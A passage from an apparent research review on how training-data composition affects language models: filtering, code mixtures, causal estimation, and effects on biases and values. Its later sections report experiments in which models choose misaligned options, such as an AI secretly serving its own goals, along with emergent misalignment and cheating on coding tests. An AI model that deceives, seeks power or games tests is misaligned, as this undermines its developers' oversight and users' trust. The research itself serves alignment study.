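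A milder form of the collapse exists in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google with 99 tokens deliberately left unused. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. It averaged 0.78 between unused tokens and 0.09 between used ones in the 1-billion-parameter model, and 0.24 and 0.01 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems. It still learned to solve them with unused tokens as symbols, but took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy, compared with fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

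Deployed models rarely receive a token that was absent from their training data, because a tokeniser splits an unfamiliar name into familiar pieces. In a smaller experiment, Lazić and colleagues built each symbol from several letters and tested models on new combinations of familiar letters. The models did well on new symbols of the lengths used in training, but worse on symbols even one letter longer. The collapse doesn't explain this drop, since every letter had appeared in training. Failures on entirely new tokens are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a new name.

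### Selecting corpora and forcing a property on them

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* that knowing the frequencies does not rule out confounding. They generate text with probabilistic finite automata. Each automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, and each arrow has a symbol and a probability. To produce a string, a program moves from state to state, choosing arrows according to their probabilities and writing down their symbols, until it stops.

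In one automaton, the first step leads to one of two branches. One produces strings of a's, which are easy to learn. The other produces strings with an odd number of b's, which are hard for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Making the b branch more likely gives the model more examples of the hard task, but it also changes the typical length of the strings. If the model improves, a researcher can't tell which change caused it.

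Suppose we want to know how well models learn a symbol that occurs exactly 50 times in the corpus. One approach is to generate corpora from many automata and select those in which the symbol happens to occur 50 times. Statisticians call this conditioning. The other is to make every automaton produce a corpus with 50 occurrences, which is an intervention. If M is the model's error, a is an automaton and N is the number of occurrences, the two averages are:

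selecting: E[M | N = 50] = Σ E[M | a, N = 50] × P(a | N = 50)

forcing: E[M | do(N = 50)] = Σ E[M | a, N = 50] × P(a)

Both sums run over all the automata, and only the weights differ. Selection gives more weight to automata that tend to produce 50 occurrences. Forcing keeps each automaton's original weight, as the back-door formula does for each value of a confounder.

The results can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, two automata are equally common, but one is easy to learn and the other is hard, and the easy one produces most of the corpora with few occurrences.

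| Occurrences | Error, easy automaton | Error, hard automaton | Share of selected corpora from the easy one | Average error, selecting | Average error, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

More occurrences lower the error for both automata. Forcing more occurrences reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.24. In the selected corpora, however, the average error rises from 0.14 to 0.24, because more of those corpora now come from the hard automaton.

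To give a corpus an exact number of occurrences, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues calculate, for each state, the probability of every possible number of later occurrences. A program then sets how many occurrences each string will have, and chooses each arrow with probabilities adjusted for how many are still needed. If they instead generated whole corpora until one had the right count, the expected number of attempts would grow exponentially as that count moved away from the typical one.

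They found the same reversal in practice. They generated 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols, and for 97 of them they forced the number of times a chosen symbol or state occurred. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the automaton's, and counted only the part that concerned the chosen symbol or state. In selected corpora, error rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times, then fell. When they forced the count, error fell as occurrences increased. They attribute the difference to automata that naturally produce few occurrences being easier to learn.

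Another experiment kept the same 40 states and arrows and varied only the probabilities. At low counts, the two methods' errors differed by roughly a factor of ten or more at three of the eight states shown. At another state, the two curves were almost parallel. The size of the confounding in one part of a language therefore can't be inferred from its size in another.

Forcing a symbol's count also changes other properties of the corpus. If the number of strings stays at 500, adding occurrences of one symbol must lengthen some strings or displace other symbols, so the measured effect combines the count with whatever else changes in each automaton's strings. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues test models on the same automaton that generated the training corpus, so the study is about how much data a model needs, not about transfer.

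The experiment with odd numbers of b's helps distinguish a shortage of data from other limits. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error levelled off, while the error of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. When more examples stop helping one architecture but continue to help another, the corpus is probably not the main obstacle.

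Among these automata, the rare cases were easier, so selection hid a real benefit of having more data. In studies that count how often things occur in real text, confounding can likewise hide an effect of frequency as well as exaggerate one.

### How closely natural corpora resemble these languages

The clearest failure in these studies occurs only with an extreme corpus, one with 100 tokens, two rules and every token confined to one role. In web text, most shortcuts are right only some of the time. For example, a model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country as the larger still makes errors, so training keeps pushing it towards a better method. At full bias in Li and Webb's task, the shortcut is always right, so there are no errors for training to correct.

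*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested intermediate levels of skew. The networks learned to infer an order from pairwise comparisons, such as "Leo is taller than Max" and "Max is taller than Owen". The training data contained 100 orderings of the same items, and the kth most common ordering had a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. At α = 0 all orderings were equally common, and at α = 10 almost all the data showed one ordering.

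As skew increased, the networks became better at recalling familiar orderings and worse at working out new ones from the prompt, but they did both well for values of α from 2 to 4. By the formula, the most common ordering makes up about 61% of the data when α is 2 and about 92% when it is 4. Networks can therefore learn a general procedure from a very uneven corpus, as long as enough of it differs from the most common pattern.

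Skew still affected how the networks used that procedure. When the prompt reversed an ordering that had been very frequent in training, the networks followed the familiar order if they answered immediately, and scored below chance on most comparisons. They recovered when they could work through the steps first. Russin and colleagues found the same tendency in large language models, using real orders such as the populations of US states. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, accuracy was higher when the prompt agreed with the real order. Reasoning raised accuracy on reversed prompts in 98 of the 110. In these cases, the composition of the training data affected a model's first answer more than it limited what the model could work out.

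Real pretraining data is also much more varied than these artificial languages. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and web text requires far more than two rules. Li and Webb's results suggest that both should favour general solutions. But a corpus can be varied overall and still have little variety on a particular subject. An obscure fact may appear in only one or two wordings, which is close to the lowest diversity that Behnia and colleagues tested. Some words also have nearly fixed roles in ordinary language, since "Alice" is almost always a name and "tall" almost never is. Results from highly biased data are therefore more likely to apply to rare facts and fixed roles than to a model's general abilities.

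Chan and colleagues come closest to connecting the two settings, because they mixed invented comparison questions into natural text. Their models, with 163 million parameters, showed the early preference for familiar countries whatever the share of questions in the corpus. When there were no questions, or they made up one token in 10,000, the models then came to always prefer either the first or the last country in the prompt, and never learned to compare areas. When questions made up one token in 100, the models learned to compare areas within the first 1,000 steps.

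A similar sequence occurred in OLMo 2 models, which trained only on natural text with its usual skew. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models never got beyond the preference for a position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion, so the skew did not prevent the two largest models from learning the comparison. The similarity suggests that small experiments can predict the order in which larger models learn, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that the data caused this order in the OLMo 2 models, because they did not retrain them on a changed corpus.

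## Experiments that change the shares of code, web text and other sources

The shares of a corpus add up to 100%, so a developer who raises one source's share has to lower another's. Suppose a corpus is 80% web text, 10% books and 10% code. To reach 20% code at the same total size, the developer could cut web text to 70%, drop the books, or shrink both in proportion, to 71.1% and 8.9%. All three options double the amount of code, but they could produce quite different models. An experiment that keeps the total size fixed therefore measures the combined effect of adding one source and removing another, such as adding code and removing books.

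### Replacing language with code, or adding code to it

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained models with 374 million parameters on mixtures of C4 and code from GitHub. They used two designs. In the competitive design, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0% to 90% were code. In the additive design, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of language, with code on top:

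total tokens = language tokens ÷ (1 − share of code)

The largest share of code in this design is 50%, which brings the total to 264 billion tokens. The study also trained models on the same total numbers of tokens using language alone, and repeated each mixture with five random seeds.

An invented example shows why the designs can disagree.

| Corpus | Language tokens | Code tokens | Invented test score |
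|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 billion | 0 | 60% |
| B | 66 billion | 66 billion | 57% |
| C | 132 billion | 132 billion | 64% |
| D | 264 billion | 0 | 66% |

B and C are both half code. B scores 3 points lower than A because code replaced half of its language data. C, with code added, scores 4 points higher than A, but it also had twice as much training. D, which used the extra training for language instead, scores 2 points higher than C. A developer with a fixed training budget needs the comparison of B with A, and one who can train for longer needs the other two.

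### Code and unseen combinations

Petty and colleagues fine-tuned their models for three tasks and tested them on unseen combinations. In COGS and COGS-vf, the model translates a sentence into a logical description, with COGS-vf using a simpler notation. Some test sentences put a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as a subject when the fine-tuning examples had it only as an object. Others put a familiar structure in a new position, such as "on the mat" attached to a subject instead of an object. In the third task, the model turns an English sentence into its passive version. They also tested the models without fine-tuning on tasks from BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests, excluding those about code.

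They fitted a straight line to the scores on each test. The table gives the change in percentage points that these lines predict between no code and 50% code. The last column is for models that received the same extra training on language alone. The paper reports those results only for the fine-tuned tests.

| Test | Code replaces language | Code added to language | Extra language only |
|---|---|---|---|
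| COGS, words in new roles | +1.1 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| COGS, structures in new positions | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| COGS-vf, words in new roles | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| COGS-vf, structures in new positions | +7.4 | +8.3 | −2.4 |
| English passives | −20.8 | −13.2 | −9.7 |
| One-digit arithmetic | +3.1 | +8.6 | |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +6.1 | +19.9 | |
| General knowledge | −4.2 | −4.9 | |
| Shared meaning of word parts | −4.7 | −2.5 | |
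| Reasoning about fantasy stories | −2.4 | −3.1 | |
| Implied yes or no | −0.7 | +0.3 | |

The clearest gain is on new structures in COGS-vf, where accuracy was under 20% without code. Extra language data did not help there, so longer training can't explain the gain. To test whether code had merely taught the models to follow the notation's rules better, Petty and colleagues checked whether the brackets in each answer balanced. Code generally made little difference to this. The check is crude, because an answer with balanced brackets can still break the notation's other rules.

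The loss on passives is harder to attribute to code. Accuracy fell even when the amount of language stayed the same, so a shortage of English text is not the whole reason, but it also fell when language was added without code. The fitted lines are also rough. The two lines for passives in the additive design should start from the same point, because a mixture without code is just language, but they start 14 points apart. Arithmetic scores in the competitive design don't follow a straight line either. They peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to fall. The larger gains in the additive design may come partly from longer training.

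Across the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code made the effects more spread out, and the tasks that benefited most gained more than chance would explain. The average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), so this result does not fully support the paper's conclusion that code helps on balance.

All the models were fine-tuned on the same examples, but the pretraining mixture changed how well they generalised to combinations missing from those examples. Including code helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The models were small, and the code included comments in ordinary English, which may have contributed to the improvements.

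### Removing one source at a time

Earlier work varied more sources but controlled the amount of text less closely. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing the age of the text, the filters or the sources. To test the effect of sources, they divided the Pile into nine groups and removed one group at a time, then tested the models on 27 sets of questions.

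Removing Common Crawl, the general web text, lowered average scores by 4.9%. Removing books, which were 7% of the corpus, lowered them by 2.8%. Removing code, which was 19%, lowered them by 0.2%. On academic questions, removing academic papers raised scores by 2.2%, but removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web text covers so many topics that it makes up for the missing papers. This would fit the other evidence that variety helps, but Common Crawl was also the largest source, at 27% of the corpus, so removing it shrank the corpus and raised every other source's share by more than a third. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for most conditions, so the smallest differences could easily be variation between runs.

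In "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data", removing the 9% of C4 with the lowest quality scores raised average question-answering results by 2.5%, while removing the 24% most likely to be offensive lowered them by 2.7%. A one-year gap between the pretraining text and the test lowered the main models' scores by 0.41 points on average, even after fine-tuning on text from the same period as the test. The drop was only 0.08 points for models with 20 million parameters, so a study that used only small models could miss the effect of the text's age.

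### When unfiltered text overtakes filtered text

A change of scale can reverse the effect of filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two occurrences of words like "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
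| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text that also passes a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version, from a short run to many passes through the data. They measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text, all cleaned or generated, so the test did not favour messy web pages. Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on the first four filtered versions, however long they trained. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained on any filtered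 version, and larger models reached this point sooner.

Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. This hardly matters in a short run, because the model repeats little of the text. But in a run of 10 billion tokens, a model would go through the RefinedWeb version about 115 times and the unfiltered sample only about 15 times. The discarded text then has value simply because the model has not already learned what it contains.

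The paper also proves, for a very simple linear model, that unrelated tasks interfere with one another when the model has too little capacity but not when it has enough. A large language model may similarly be able to learn from poor text without losing what it learned from good text. To test this, the researchers added documents whose words were in random order. Small models got worse, but models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them, perhaps because a scrambled document still places "France" near "Paris".

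The researchers still expect that enough documents naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model the wrong answer. In a check on four exam subjects, GPT-5-mini judged that web documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This may be why unfiltered text did so little damage.

Current pretraining runs are also far from the point where this reversal would occur. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. For the full 240 trillion tokens, the researchers project that the reversal would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. That projection extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they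 tested.

### What small models can predict

The developers of Olmo 3 used small models to choose a data mixture. This can work if mixtures rank in the same order on small models as on larger ones, even if the small models score much lower. *Olmix* (2026) compared the rankings from small models with those from 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The rankings agreed closely when the small models had more than 15 million parameters, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for models with 1 million.

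This agreement is consistent with the reversal in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. Two models can rank mixtures the same way when both have plenty of fresh text, but differently when one trains long enough to exhaust the better sources. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the losses of small and large models generally correlated strongly, though the relationship depended somewhat on the test. Estimates from small models are therefore most reliable when the larger model is only modestly bigger and repeats its data a similar amount. They are least reliable for a filter that discards most of the text, because the harm from discarding it appears only in large models and long runs.

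### Source shares as treatments

Developers can use the results of many small experiments to estimate the effects of untried mixtures. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, did this with 512 training runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The data came from five sources: coding, mathematics, knowledge, safety and following instructions. The researchers were choosing data for fine-tuning, so the study is evidence about the method more than about pretraining corpora.

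For each run, they sampled a pool of examples and calculated three statistics for it, describing its difficulty, complexity and writing quality. They then drew the five shares at random, trained on 100,000 examples in those proportions and measured the average score on a set of tests. In causal terms, the shares are the treatment and the score is the outcome. Their model is:

score ≈ g(X) + θ₁(X) × log T₁ + … + θ₅(X) × log T₅

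X is the pool's statistics, and T₁ to T₅ are the shares. The term g(X) is the part of the score that depends only on the pool. Each θ is the effect of one source, and this effect can vary between pools. Because of the logarithm, raising a share from 5% to 10% counts as much as raising it from 20% to 40%.

Because the shares must add up to 100%, a developer can't change one without changing another, so no single θ describes the full effect of a change. In a hypothetical example, θ is 3 for mathematics and 1 for knowledge, and each has a 20% share. Moving 10 percentage points from knowledge to mathematics changes the score by 3 × log(30/20) + 1 × log(10/20), using natural logarithms, or 1.22 − 0.69, a gain of about half a point.

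Tang and colleagues estimated the effects by double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Predict each run's score from the pool's statistics alone, and do the same for its log shares. The predictions for a run come from models fitted to other runs.
2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values. This leaves the parts of the score and the shares that the pool's statistics don't explain.
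3. Estimate how the remaining score changes with the remaining shares, allowing the relationship to vary with the pool's statistics.

One version of the method then gives each source a share in proportion to its θ, or no share if its θ is negative. With only the two sources from the invented example, mathematics would get 75% and knowledge 25%. The other version uses the fitted model to score 100,000 random mixtures and averages the best 100.

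Tang and colleagues drew the shares at random, so there was no confounding between the pool and the mixture. Double machine learning, often used to remove confounding, can still reduce noise here and show how the effects differ between pools. Frauen and colleagues also suggest using it to reduce noise. They propose learning how performance depends on the shares of a pretraining corpus, and CausalMix implements much the same idea for fine-tuning data.

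The effects of the mixture would be harder to estimate from developers' existing records, because anything else a team changed along with it could be a confounder. Frauen and colleagues point out that collecting more data can't remove the bias from a comparison. Tang and colleagues accept that their estimates would be weaker evidence of causation if developers had chosen the mixtures in response to earlier results.

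### Carrying an estimate to a new pool

Tang and colleagues used the 512 small runs to choose a mixture of 800,000 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters. On the tests they had used to fit the method, its two versions averaged 61.8 and 62.3, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. On tests they had held back, the two versions averaged 49.1 and 48.0, slightly below the 49.6 for equal shares. The chosen mixtures may therefore have suited the tests used for fitting more than they improved the model in general.

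They also applied the fitted model to a new pool of long worked solutions in mathematics and code, and trained a different 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples. The average score was 66.7, compared with 63.8 for equal shares. This is encouraging, but two sources leave only one share to choose, and scores on one mathematics test varied by about 20 points between methods.

Even with random assignment in the old pools, the estimates apply to a new pool only if the three statistics capture everything about a pool that changes the effect of its mixture, and if the new pool's statistics fall within the range of the old ones. The second condition is doubtful here because all 512 pools came from the same dataset and the new one contained much longer solutions. There is also little evidence so far that the statistics capture the important differences between pools, since leaving them out lowered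 the 7-billion-parameter model's average only to 61.3.

The effects must also stay similar with a larger model and a longer training run. The three statistics don't measure how much text each source contains or how often the model will repeat it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, whether the filtered or unfiltered corpus was better depended on both the amount of repetition and the size of the model.

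## Effects of the corpus on a model's biases and values

Models have tendencies as well as knowledge, and may, for example, favour whichever option sounds more reassuring or resist being shut down. The pronoun edits by Nadkarni and colleagues weakened a gender bias, so the corpus can shape at least some tendencies. Other researchers have tested whether the corpus also shapes broader tendencies, and whether these appear in situations it doesn't describe.

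### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Many people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. Language models show similar cognitive biases. These biases could come from pretraining or from fine-tuning on instruction data, which consists of example requests and answers.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining on a model's biases from those of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds and measured 32 biases.

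Each bias score is the difference between a model's answers to two versions of a question, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. To test anchoring, for example, one version asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and the other first asks whether it should be more than 74%.

Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models that shared instruction data should be close together if biases came mainly from that data, while models built from the same pretrained model should be close together if biases came mainly from pretraining.

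| How the models are grouped | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| At random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The pretrained model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but a score of 0.104 is still low and means the groups overlap a lot.

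Results for two of the biases also suggest that pretraining can influence how a model responds to fine-tuning, even when the effect isn't visible beforehand. These biases are the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over risky ones, and a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on them. After fine-tuning on their original data, OLMo's scores were negative and T5's were positive, and most models' scores kept the same sign when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data.

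The experiment can't show that the corpus caused the grouping. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and any of these could explain it. The three seeds repeat only the fine-tuning, so the comparison covers only two pretrained models. Even two models pretrained on the same text might form separate groups, since van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of gender bias varied a lot between such models. A second comparison, using Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned, gave the same pattern but has the same weakness. To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers have to pretrain the same architecture on different corpora.

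### Text about how AI systems behave

An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues other ends, for example by deceiving them. Web text contains many stories and articles about misaligned AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained on such text learns to expect an AI assistant to behave that way, and then does so itself.

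They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline used a model that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained on unfiltered text. The other models differed in one of two ways:

- **Filtering.** A list of words and phrases flagged documents about AI, and documents in which an intelligent non-human, such as a robot, appeared alongside negative terms. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text. Repeats of other documents took their place.
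- **Adding documents.** Language models wrote millions of articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one set it takes the aligned option, and in the other the misaligned one. Either set made up about 1% of the training text.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which they based on a textbook.

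The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. "Later training" means fine-tuning on about two million conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers. For the last two columns, the prompt also included a statement that the model was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after later training | Textbook questions, after later training |
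|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
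| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Adding aligned documents cut misaligned answers to the article questions from 45% to 9%, and the rate stayed at 9% after later training. The effect was about as large on the textbook questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model only slightly preferred the aligned answers, and adding misaligned documents, which raised the rate to 51%, removed that preference. Adding misaligned documents at the end of training resulted in a rate of 73.5%, the clearest evidence that they can make a model prefer misaligned answers.

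The documents added at the end of training had a larger immediate effect than those spread throughout, although they came to only about 500 million tokens, roughly a tenth as many. This fits the finding by Lesci and colleagues that models retain the most from the most recent batches.

### Why adding documents worked better than filtering

Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned very little about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, which gives the model the choice and a reason for it. Once the aligned documents were in the corpus, filtering made little further difference, especially after later training.

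The comparison also favours the added documents because the researchers wrote them to match the test. The filter was much less precise, since they designed it to miss as little as possible. It also removed neutral text about AI, such as a news report on a public discussion of the ethics of military AI, so its effect combines the loss of negative stories with the loss of neutral information.

Later training might have had a larger effect if its safety examples had covered the behaviour being tested. They were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power. Adding aligned documents to pretraining is evidently not the only way to get a low score, because OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model, which was pretrained without these added documents, gave misaligned answers to only 7.7% of the article questions after its own later training.

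### Situations further from the documents

The textbook questions were new to the models, but they had the same format and covered similar dilemmas. Tice and colleagues found much less transfer when the documents and the test had less in common. Adding novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion helped much less than adding documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because most of a novel is about other things. The aligned documents also had little effect on general personality traits such as extraversion.

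They also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. All four main models showed it after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One version trained on 340 million tokens of aligned documents, one on the same amount of misaligned documents, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without safety training.

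On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three versions ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. They mostly disappeared in other tests:

- In conversations, the versions trained on aligned and on misaligned documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the misaligned documents led to better behaviour than the aligned ones.
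- In tasks where the model acts for itself, such as impossible coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

The misaligned documents did not make the model worse, which suggests that it was not simply imitating the AI systems it read about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment problems more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour more efficiently from later training. This would also fit the odd result in the table above, where misaligned documents spread throughout pretraining led to fewer misaligned answers after later training than unfiltered text did. Another possibility is that the documents help a model recognise when someone is testing it.

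### Demonstrations and descriptions

Documents about good behaviour can describe a principle or show someone applying it. The difference matters because developers can't demonstrate the right choice in every situation a model might face. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter that never mentions cost. One of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew bars any crew that has already completed three voyages that week.

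Researchers first trained models on up to a billion tokens of documents about a charter of seven rules, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 example assignments. In one experiment, five of the rules determined the choices in the examples, and the other two appeared only in the documents. All the models learned the five rules almost perfectly. For the other two, training on the documents raised rule-following from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3, which has 27 billion.

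Baines and colleagues then removed every document that demonstrated either of these two rules, and replaced it with the same amount of text describing the rules in general terms. They report that the benefit was "reduced by a factor of" 0.73 for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. Taken literally, this would mean dividing by 0.73, which would make the benefit larger. The factors could be either the share of the benefit that was lost or the share that remained, and the two readings imply quite different results:

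| Model | No charter documents | With demonstrations | Descriptions only, if the factor is the share lost | Descriptions only, if it is the share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | 28% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 26% | 37% | 33% | 30% |

GLM kept either 27% or 73% of the benefit, and Gemma either 65% or 35%. On either reading, both models did worse without the demonstrations, but the factors alone don't establish how much worse, or which model relied more on the demonstrations.

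A second experiment, on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, gives a clearer figure. In every fine-tuning example, the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show whether to follow the charter or minimise cost. The test then used cases where the two conflict. The model followed the charter in 22% of these cases without charter documents, 65% with the usual documents and 37% with documents that had no worked examples. Descriptions alone therefore produced about a third of the benefit. Neither set of documents helped much with the two rules missing from fine-tuning.

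The learned motive was also easy to override. After fine-tuning on the same kind of ambiguous examples, GLM followed the charter in 90% of conflicts. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that share fell to 13%. The model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a model's stated values can be a poor guide to how it acts.

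These results come mainly from one artificial setting, usually with one training run per condition. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, fine-tuning models on some of its rules made them less likely to use the rest.

### How far later misalignment spreads

The corpus could also affect how a model generalises from harmful fine-tuning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this in an artificial language with several domains and tasks. A domain determines which sequences appear in the prompt, and a task determines how to answer. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last item in the sequence or the first. The researchers call one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful. The experiment had four steps:

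1. Pretrain small models from scratch, with misaligned answers making up between 32.5% and 100% of the examples.
2. Fine-tune each model to give the aligned answer everywhere.
3. Fine-tune it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain.
4. Measure how much misaligned answers increase in other domains.

On the easiest task, the increase was between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining mixture. On the hardest, the increase went from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned pretraining examples grew. Part of this could be because the third step worked better, so Askin and colleagues also divided the spread by the misalignment in the fine-tuned domain. That ratio rose from 20% to 37%. Judging by these figures, misalignment in the fine-tuned domain rose only from about 35% to 41%, so most of the change came from misalignment spreading further.

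Pretraining composition affected generalisation even after fine-tuning had trained every model to give aligned answers. One explanation is that, on a hard task, brief fine-tuning suppresses the behaviour learned in pretraining without replacing it. A model pretrained only on misaligned answers had never seen the aligned ones before fine-tuning.

The result is compatible with the finding that aligned documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Those documents made up about 1% of the corpus, whereas Askin and colleagues changed the share of misaligned answers by more than 60 percentage points. The labels in their experiment are arbitrary, so it can't show whether stories about harmful AI would have the same effect as the misaligned answers.

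### A general disposition or imitation

The results from *Alignment Pretraining*, OpenAI and the charter experiments mostly fit the idea that models imitate the cases they have read about better than the idea that a corpus gives them a general disposition, such as honesty. If models imitate, the effect should depend on demonstrations and fade as situations become less similar to those cases. A general disposition should extend to unfamiliar situations, and a description of the principle should be enough to produce it. Some of the benefit did remain when the documents only described the rules.

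The best evidence for a general disposition comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which introduced a method of training a model first on documents that discuss how it should behave and why, then on examples of the behaviour. In a demonstration, Anthropic gave two models identical fine-tuning on preferences between cheeses, but the documents they had trained on earlier explained those preferences by different values. Each model then applied its own value well beyond cheese, to new items and to political opinions in areas such as art and transport. However, the documents had already taught the models these values, so the models did not have to infer them from the examples.

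The two sets of findings are compatible if the corpus mainly supplies a default that a model follows when later training doesn't specify the right behaviour. The cheese preferences fitted either value, and the ambiguous voyages fitted either motive, so the earlier documents determined which one the model adopted. A few conflicting examples were enough to reverse the result. This could also explain why the aligned documents had a lasting effect in *Alignment Pretraining*, where later training included little about deception or seeking power. It doesn't explain why misaligned documents sometimes improved behaviour.

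Nearly all of this evidence comes from documents that researchers wrote for the experiments and added in large amounts. The filtering comparison is the only direct test of how ordinary web text about AI affects values. Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned answers to the article questions by 14 points before later training and by 6 points after it. The comparison used one pretraining run for each corpus.

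## Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date

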